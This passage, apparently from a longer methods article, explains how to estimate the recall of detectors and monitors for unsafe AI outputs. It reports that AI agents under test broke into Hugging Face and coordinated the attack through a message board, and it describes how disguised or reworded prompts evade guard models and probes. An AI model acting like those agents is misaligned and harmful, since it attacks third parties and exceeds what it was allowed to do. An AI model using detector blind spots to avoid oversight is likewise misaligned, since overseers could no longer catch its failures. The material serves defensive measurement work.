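The detector's catches give some information about the mix of plain and disguised unsafe outputs in traffic. In the ten-million-output example, suppose that 970 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs in the flagged pool are plain and 30 are disguised. Dividing each count by the recall for its kind gives 970/0.98 + 30/0.60, or a total of about 1,040 unsafe outputs, so overall recall is about 96%. This assumes that the test cases of each kind are as hard to detect as the real ones.

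The calculation fails for kinds of text that the detector almost never catches. Waibl's team also disguised harmful requests in 13 ways, including drawing the text as a picture made of keyboard characters. The median detector caught 11.6% of these, and 17 of the 19 detectors caught fewer than half. At 11.6%, each one caught in traffic would count as about nine. If a detector caught none, the calculation would add nothing to the total, even if traffic contained thousands.

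Disguising the same requests in many ways also makes a test set look larger than it is. The researchers made 6,406 disguised prompts from 720 plain ones, and used a separate tool to make another 9,069 from 11. Prompts that share an original are clustered, like pairs of articles from one news story. Waibl and colleagues used a design effect to widen their recall intervals to account for such clustering.

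The way a test set was written can favour particular detectors. In an early run, a small model from Mistral caught about 97% of 1,100 harmful requests, outperforming the other detectors by a wide margin. A modified Mistral model had written 380 of those requests. After another model rephrased them, the Mistral detector's recall on the full set fell to 94%, while no other detector's changed materially. That three-point fall across the full set implies a fall of roughly nine points on the rephrased requests.

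### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A detector's training data may also include the examples later used to test it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten detectors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or academic research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

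Those figures measure accuracy on two sets with different shares of harmless prompts. The public set has 500 out of 1,300, and the new set has only 10 out of 145. Young also reports each detector's recall over both sets together, which is enough to calculate a range for its recall on each set.

| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
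| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges in the last two columns cover every possible split of a detector's errors between the harmful and harmless prompts in the new set. They do not include sampling error, which is about eight points either way for that set.

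Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught a far smaller share of the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard's accuracy halved, but its recall hardly changed. It passes 97% of harmless prompts, so its accuracy is higher on a set that contains many of them.

Young suggests that some detectors were trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the new prompts may just be different or harder. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so a recall of about a third is no better than 90% as an estimate for real traffic. Differences in scoring may also affect recall. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial". In the BELLS-O test of plain harmful requests, its recall was 94.9% if that verdict counted as a flag and 82.3% if it did not.

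*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes on unfamiliar datasets more systematically. Fomin trained the probes on activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The area under the ROC curve was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

Recall varied much more than that fall suggests. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts.

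| Dataset left out of training | Malicious prompts | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% |

Pooling all 23,120 prompts gives a recall of 75.4%, with a margin of error of about half a point if the prompts are independent. But there are only six observations for estimating recall on a new kind of attack, one for each dataset. Their average is 73%, and the usual t interval extends 22 points either way. Even this wide interval assumes that the six datasets are a random sample of future attacks, which they are not.

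The results did not carry over between models either. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent prompts, while one on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Fomin warns that leaving out a dataset can understate the problem if the others were built in a similar way, and that it does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The check still takes little effort, and a team whose test cases come from several sources can leave each source out of training in turn and report the lowest recall alongside the average.

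Input length and context can affect detection as much as the type of attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks failed to generalise to long inputs, which are common in production. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of detectors on South-East Asian languages and cultures, found that the best detector was notably weak at detecting harmful replies to harmless-looking prompts. Detectors were more likely to flag a reply if the prompt was harmful, whether or not the reply was. In the BELLS-O output set, every harmful reply follows a harmful request, so recall measured on it may overestimate recall for a model that produces harmful outputs unprompted.

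### When it is unclear whether an induced example is positive

A reader can usually tell from the text whether a reply explains how to build a weapon. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples needed to test detectors of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

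Researchers often induce deception by placing a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it, but the model may then be playing a character without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only an automatic response to the name.

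Testing on such examples could make a detector look better or worse than it is. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could recognise every case of strategic deception and still might not flag a reflex at all. A team that tested it on the Alice model would then measure a recall near zero. A detector that recognises role-play could do very well on the same test and miss strategic deception. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on a model's written reasoning sound for current models, but doubt that such labels will remain a complete solution.

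### The overlap of two detectors

Running two detectors on the same traffic is a way to estimate the misses without constructed examples. Ecologists developed the method, capture–recapture, to count animals, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a modern version to deaths in the Gaza war. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses using it when two inspectors check the same products for faults.

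Suppose reviewers confirm that the first detector caught A unsafe outputs and the second caught B. The estimate is

$$\text{total}=\frac{A\times B}{\text{overlap}}$$

If the first detector caught 100 unsafe outputs and the second caught 80, with 60 in common, then the first caught 60 of the second's 80. Its estimated recall is therefore 75%, and the estimated total is 100/0.75, or about 133. Together the detectors found 120, which leaves an estimated 13 that both missed.

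The Wilson interval for 60 of 80 runs from 65% to 83%. It treats the second detector's catches as a random sample of all unsafe outputs, which is true only if the first detector is equally likely to catch an output whether or not the second one does. If both detectors miss the same 100 further cases, the counts of 100, 80 and 60 do not change, but the true total is 233 and the first detector's recall is 43%.

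Language models often make the same errors, but the estimate can fail even when the detectors aren't especially similar. Suppose there are 500 plain and 500 disguised unsafe outputs, and each detector independently catches 98% of the plain ones and 10% of the disguised ones. Each catches 540, including about 485 that the other also catches. The estimated total is 601, so each detector's estimated recall is 90%, although its true recall is 54%. The recall estimate is too high because an output that one detector caught is probably plain, so the other detector probably caught it too.

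Applying the formula separately to each kind of output corrects this, since the plain and disguised outputs would each give an estimate of 500. But reviewers would have to sort the caught outputs correctly, and the estimate for disguised outputs would depend on only about five that both detectors caught. The bias is reversed when two detectors specialise in different harms, because they catch few of the same outputs and the formula then overstates the total and understates recall.

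With a third detector, a team can check whether the other two overlap more than expected among the outputs the third caught. However many detectors it uses, the team still needs some assumption to estimate how many unsafe outputs all of them missed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related formula to estimate how much its search has yet to find, and treats the result as a minimum that covers only what the search could have found. A safety team should likewise read an overlap estimate as a likely lower limit on the number of unsafe outputs, and the recall calculated from it as a likely upper limit.

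It is safer to use the overlap to decide which outputs to label. Webber notes that when several searches cover the same collection, their overlaps form natural strata. A team can sample separately from the outputs that both detectors flagged, those that only one flagged and those that neither flagged, then scale up the count from each group. This doesn't require the detectors to be independent, but most of the labels again go to outputs that neither flagged.

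### Making rare failures more common

A team can also collect positives by putting the same prompt to the model many times, because each reply is partly random. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, did this with 5,694 prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe replies was 7.50% with five replies per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe replies in the first five, 790 produced at least one in the longer run.

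They also trained a classifier on the first five replies to predict which of the 4,923 prompts would fail later. The highest-ranked tenth contained 25% of the 790 that did. This method collects unsafe replies in the model's own style with little effort, but the collection over-represents prompts like those that had already failed. To estimate a failure rate from it, a team would have to weight the prompts by their chances of selection.

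Repeated sampling becomes too expensive when the model fails once in 10,000 replies or less. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling instead. The researchers steer the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely. They then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

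$$P(\text{unsafe})\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}h_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here k is the number of sampled replies. For each reply, h is 1 if a judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model writes it, and q is the probability that the steered model does. If the steered model writes a harmful reply with a probability of 1% and the original model with a probability of 0.001%, the reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

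The researchers tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Most estimates from 1,000 steered replies per request were close to those from 10,000 ordinary replies. They estimated that steering reduced the number of replies needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and they could estimate probabilities of about 0.01% from 500 steered replies. At that probability, there is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary replies would include no harmful ones.

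This comparison left out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, that was 82% of the requests, so the direct counts do not test the method on the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and a language-model judge decides which replies are harmful.

The probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one request is a poor guide to the probability for another, even when the second only rewords the first. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without asking it to get round the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

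### Extrapolating from an amplified model

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from a model before and after fine-tuning that made some failure rare. In their main example, the failure is an insecure way of comparing two secret codes. The method has three steps:

1. Amplify: reverse the changes that fine-tuning made to the probability of each next word or word fragment, and keep going past the original model until failures are common.
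2. Locate: generate outputs at several strengths without labelling them, and measure how far their probabilities have moved from the original model's. Use this to choose a strength at which the logarithm of the failure rate should still be changing along a straight line.
3. Estimate: label 1,024 outputs at that strength, and extrapolate the line back to the fine-tuned model.

The labelled batch gives both the failure rate and the slope of the line, because the probabilities of the failed outputs show how quickly each becomes more common with amplification. In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at a point 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate for the fine-tuned model. If each step back cut the rate fivefold, the fine-tuned model's rate would be about 0.0017%, but if each step cut it fourfold, the rate would be 0.006%,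 more than three times as high.

The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, and direct counting at such rates can require hundreds of thousands of outputs. Some of the direct counts are imprecise. One is based on five failures, which is compatible with an expected number from 1.6 to 11.7.

The same 1,024 outputs can also give an importance-sampling estimate. Five of the longer coding tasks show that the two estimates fail in different circumstances. "Forms also seen" is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

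| Rate by direct count | Forms also seen | Extrapolated estimate ÷ count | Reweighted estimate ÷ count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting works well when the amplified model fails in the same ways as the real one. In the first row the two models fail in different ways, and the reweighted estimate is about 77 times too low. Even the upper end of its 95% interval is 50 times too low, because the interval cannot account for failures that never appeared in the sample. Extrapolation is more accurate in that row, but its estimate is eight times too low in the third row and five times too high in the fourth. A team could not tell which row matched its own case, because filling in the second column requires the direct count that the method is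 meant to replace.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code. They used the steering paper's selection procedure with their own form of amplification, so the procedure's large errors on some tasks may not occur with steering.

### From a failure rate to a detector's recall

Both methods estimate how often a model fails, and neither paper measures a detector's recall. The simplest way to estimate recall from a failure rate is to divide the number of unsafe outputs the detector caught by the estimated total. In the ten-million-output example, a failure rate of 0.0111% means 1,111 unsafe outputs, and the detector caught 1,000, so its recall is 90%. A threefold error that is acceptable in a failure rate would make this recall figure useless. If the estimated rate were three times too high, recall would appear to be 30%, and if it were three times too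 low, the estimated total would be 370, fewer than the reviewers had already found.

The rate would also have to apply to the team's own traffic. Both papers use fixed prompts, whereas most real prompts have a negligible chance of producing an unsafe reply. If one prompt in 10,000 accounts for nearly all failures, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these prompts, however well the team estimates the failure rate of each sampled prompt.

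It is better to run the detector on the failures the altered model produced and calculate weighted recall as for a sample chosen by score, weighting each reply by p/q. The weights can change the result substantially. Suppose a steered model writes 100 harmful replies. The detector catches 90, each with a weight of 0.001, and misses ten, each with a weight of 0.02. Unweighted recall is 90%, but weighted recall is 0.09/0.29, or 31%, because the original model is much more likely to write the replies the detector misses. If the detector is a probe, the team has to run each reply through the original model before scoring it, since steering changes the activations the probe reads.

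The team can also estimate recall by extrapolating two rates, one for all unsafe outputs and one for those the detector doesn't flag. Recall is one minus the ratio of the second rate to the first. If the true recall is 90% and only the second rate is wrong, the estimate will be 70% when that rate is three times its true value and 97% when it is a third of it.

With either approach, the result covers only the prompts the team tried. Reweighting also leaves out any kind of failure the altered model did not produce, and those may be the failures the detector misses.

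## Whether the news-matching result carries over to unsafe outputs

Nicholls and Bright's method of calculation and their warning about accuracy apply to unsafe outputs too, but their figures for recall and precision do not, because those figures depend on what the positives are like and how common they are.

### The method and the warning

A binomial interval for recall requires random selection (or known selection probabilities), correct labels, and either independent positives or a correction for clustering. These conditions are the same for unsafe outputs as for news.

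Investigators have already used this kind of calculation on misbehaving AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relying at first on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To see how much this search had missed, METR drew 100 random messages from a board the agents used to communicate. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in the selected transcripts.

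The Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 of 15 is 4% to 48%, so even this tiny sample suggested that the search had missed most of the activity. OpenAI then looked harder and traced 6 of the 15, which moves the interval to 16% to 68%. It also sampled around 300 attack messages and traced 25% of them (interval 20% to 30%). OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, and METR linked 99 of 100 newly sampled messages to agents in it.

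Fifteen positives were useful here because the selection was so incomplete. Labelling 100 messages was enough to find them because attack messages were common. In the ten-million-output example with 111 misses, about 1.1 outputs in 10,000 are unsafe. At that rate, the news study's 20,705 labels would include about two positives instead of 59, and finding 59 would take about 530,000 labels.

The warning about accuracy applies whenever positives are rare, and it applies even more strongly to unsafe outputs because they are rarer. The news matcher made 14 errors, while answering "not related" every time would have produced 59. If a safety detector had the matcher's recall and false positive rate, then among ten million outputs with 1,111 unsafe ones, it would miss about 188 and raise about 1,937 false alarms. It would catch 83% of the unsafe outputs but make nearly twice as many errors as a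 detector that flags nothing.

### Why precision falls and recall may not

Precision depends on prevalence π as well as on recall R and the false positive rate F. The news matcher has R = 49/59 = 0.831 and F = 4/20,646, or about 0.019%. At a prevalence of 1.1 in 10,000,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}=\frac{0.00011\times0.831}{0.00011\times0.831+0.99989\times0.000194}\approx0.32$$

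| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per true positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28% (the news pairs) | 92% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 0.2 |
| 0.011% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 0.001% | 4% | 23 |

The 32% precision estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a false positive rate estimated from four errors. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate runs from about 0.005% to 0.050%, so precision could be anywhere from 64% to 16%, even if recall is exactly 83.1%. Brabec and colleagues warn that errors in measuring low false positive rates can make the precision estimate unreliable. They recommend designing the test set so that the relative errors in recall and the false positive rate are both small, whatever the set's share of positives.

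Nicholls and Bright also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.875. At a prevalence of 1.1 in 10,000, the score would be about 0.46. Brabec and colleagues show that a change in prevalence can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1 score. For example, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% scores higher than one with 60% recall and a rate of 0.01% when 1% of outputs are unsafe (0.90 against 0.75), but lower when 0.01% are unsafe (0.15 against 0.46).

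A change in prevalence alone does not affect recall. But prevalence often changes because one kind of unsafe output becomes more common, and overall recall then moves towards the detector's recall on that kind. If a new way of disguising requests spreads and the detector rarely catches the unsafe outputs that result, overall recall falls.

The false positive rate can also change. Most unrelated news articles are obviously unrelated, but safe outputs include medical advice about overdoses and fiction about murder, which may be much harder for a detector to distinguish from unsafe outputs. The matcher's 32% precision illustrates the effect of rarity, but neither that figure nor the matcher's 83% recall predicts how well a safety detector will perform.

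### Published frequencies of rare conversations

The prevalence in these examples is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of distress. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for "reality distortion" means, for instance, that the model confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information.

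| What was counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | 0.01% | – |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or plans (OpenAI) | 0.15% | 0.05% | – |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | 0.03% | – |
| Severe reality distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | – | – | 0.076% |
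| Evidence that a user's beliefs had in fact become distorted (Sharma and colleagues) | – | – | 0.048% |

OpenAI's figures describe users, whereas the unsafe output here would be a bad reply to a message from someone in distress. If one in ten replies to messages with signs of psychosis or mania were bad, the bad ones would make up only 0.001% of all replies.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect such low figures, and that its estimates may change materially. It adds that useful recall requires accepting some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. At that prevalence, a detector with 90% recall has precision above 50% only if its false positive rate is below about 0.009%, which is less than half the news matcher's rate. OpenAI's May 2026 follow-up gives no new frequencies.

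Sampling error matters little in a sample as large as the Claude study's. The study's 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. But a first classifier screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and it kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of any of the problems studied. If that share applies to severe reality distortion, the true rate is about 0.084%, which is above that interval.

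A second model then graded severity, and over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a weak check on the count of severe cases, because a "moderate" conversation graded "severe" still counts as within one level. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones and the model graded 5% of them severe, those errors alone would inflate the severe count by half.

Frequencies for AI agents are harder to interpret. The trade site SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real run triggered the highest level. These counts leave out whatever the monitor missed. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees report only what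 they notice, so their reports are not a random sample of misbehaviour.

### How else the two settings differ

Rarity raises the cost of measuring recall. The other differences affect whether the measured figure means anything for the next batch of outputs.

Whether the result carries over depends partly on how far experts agree on what counts as positive. Nicholls and Bright relied on a researcher's judgement and give no figure for agreement, so the news labels may be less certain than they look. For safety, there is some evidence from clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally common in both directions, each clinician would be right only about 82% to 87% of the time. They would surely agree far more often on ordinary traffic, but recall depends on difficult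 cases like the ones they judged.

Another difference is that users can adapt to the detector. Someone who wants forbidden instructions can keep rewording the request until a harmful reply gets through, whereas newspapers gain nothing by writing articles that a matching program cannot connect. If a detector catches 90% of harmful replies and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one that it misses. Attackers will then share and reuse the wording that worked, so recall falls after the team has measured it, and a random sample of last month's traffic gives recall only for that month.

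Unsafe outputs also change without anyone trying to evade the detector. News changes quickly as well, and the average story in the British corpus lasted 1.4 days. But two reports of the same event still tend to share unusual names and places, which the matcher looks for. Unsafe outputs have no equally stable clue, and each new model may fail in new ways. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a 2026 study by OpenAI researchers, singles out categories of misbehaviour whose frequency in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe distortion potential became more common in user-rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why, and a change in who submits ratings could explain it.

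Unsafe outputs are also more varied. A detector may be good at finding weapon recipes but not stolen passwords or replies that confirm a delusion. In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion potential, compared with under 1% of those on software. A random sample of positives would therefore contain few from software, where a different kind of failure might matter more. If 59 positives were spread evenly over the 19 categories that OpenAI's judge uses, each category would have about three. Even if the detector caught all three in a category, that would establish only that its recall there is at least 37%.

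Finally, a missed pair of articles does little harm. It may leave an article out of its story, but the clustering step can often repair that through other links. Nicholls and Bright suggest that researchers who need high precision could check the program's matches by hand. A safety team can check its detector's flags the same way, but neither check finds what was missed. Recall also counts every miss equally, so a detector that catches 99 rude replies and misses one theft of user data has a recall of 99%. A team should at least report recall separately for the most serious harms, although it will have even fewer positives for them.

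### Seven hundred positives or one

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to define a single positive. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The figure of 700 comes from a language model that classified the transcripts, so it has some labelling error.

There are 700 positives for estimating how many of these agents a detector would have flagged, but effectively little more than one for estimating how well it would do in the next incident. About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of the same research model, they had tasks from the same benchmark, and they were reading each other's messages. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread, over 90% quickly joined in.

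Suppose a detector had flagged 690 of the 700 agents. Treating the agents as independent gives a Wilson interval of 97.4% to 99.2%. Treating them as one incident that the detector caught gives a one-sided lower limit of 5%. The design effect gives answers in between. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents in the same incident, the 700 carry as much information as ten independent agents, and with 0.3, about three. Estimating the correlation requires comparing several incidents, so more transcripts from the same attack would not help.

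The right unit also depends on what happens after a flag. If one alert leads a person to shut down the whole experiment, the detector needs to catch only one agent. A detector with an independent 1% chance of catching each agent would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the 700. But if all the agents behaved in a way it could not recognise, it would miss all of them. If the detector instead has to stop each agent separately, each miss leaves an agent attacking, so recall per agent matters.

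Prevalence depends just as much on the period covered and the unit counted. The attackers made up somewhere between 1% and 4% of the agents launched, but the share might be zero in a week without an attack, so a yearly average would describe neither week. In OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages.

Sometimes no single output is positive. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge only across several conversations. An earlier conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent, and a later one contains a request that looks harmless on its own. A reviewer who labels each reply separately would record no positives, so the detector's miss would not appear in the recall figure.

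Nicholls and Bright met a milder version of this problem. Their program split coverage of the Boston marathon bombing into smaller stories, separating the immediate aftermath from the suspect's appearance in court. They let the researcher decide whether the unit should be the whole bombing or its parts. Pairs that link the aftermath to the court case are positives if the whole bombing is one story, and the matcher probably misses many of them. If the parts are separate stories, those pairs are negatives and recall is higher. A safety team faces this choice with every large incident. It should choose the unit before labelling, and report the number of incidents alongside the number of outputs.

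### What a larger budget changes

A company's safety team has resources that two academics coding articles by hand did not: risk scores that may be informative, language models that label cheaply, and far more money. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model at Pinterest costs about 95% less than human review, and that the company labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area.

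At a prevalence of 1.1 in 10,000, labelling 100,000 random outputs a day would find about 11 unsafe ones, or more than 300 a month. If risk scores enriched the sample as much as they do at Pinterest, by a factor of 6 to 11, the team would find roughly 70 to 130 a day. That is more positives in a day than the whole news-matching study had, though weighting would make them less informative than the same number from a random sample. For a detector whose misses mostly get middling scores, this largely removes the problem of too few positives. It also makes separate figures feasible for the more common kinds of harm.

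Daily labelling also helps with change, because the team can see recall falling within days or weeks instead of relying on an old validation. Labelling can start before a new model is released. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's replies and has the new model write its own, then measures how often those replies are bad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. A team could run its detector on the same replies and look for misses. This would cover new failures by the model, but not new behaviour by users after the release.

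A larger budget helps less with doubtful labels. Experts can reread everything a language model marks as unsafe, but unsafe outputs that it labels safe are harder to find, and having more borderline cases does not make them easier to label. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, daily changes in measured prevalence come less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and shifts in topic. They add that a larger sample alone does not make the metric more convincing when labelling quality is the limit. They also have to manage changes in the written policy and the labelling model, either of which can look like a change in users' behaviour.

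A team cannot collect a sample of attacks that nobody has tried yet. Even if it labels every transcript from the Hugging Face break-in, it will have seen only one attack.
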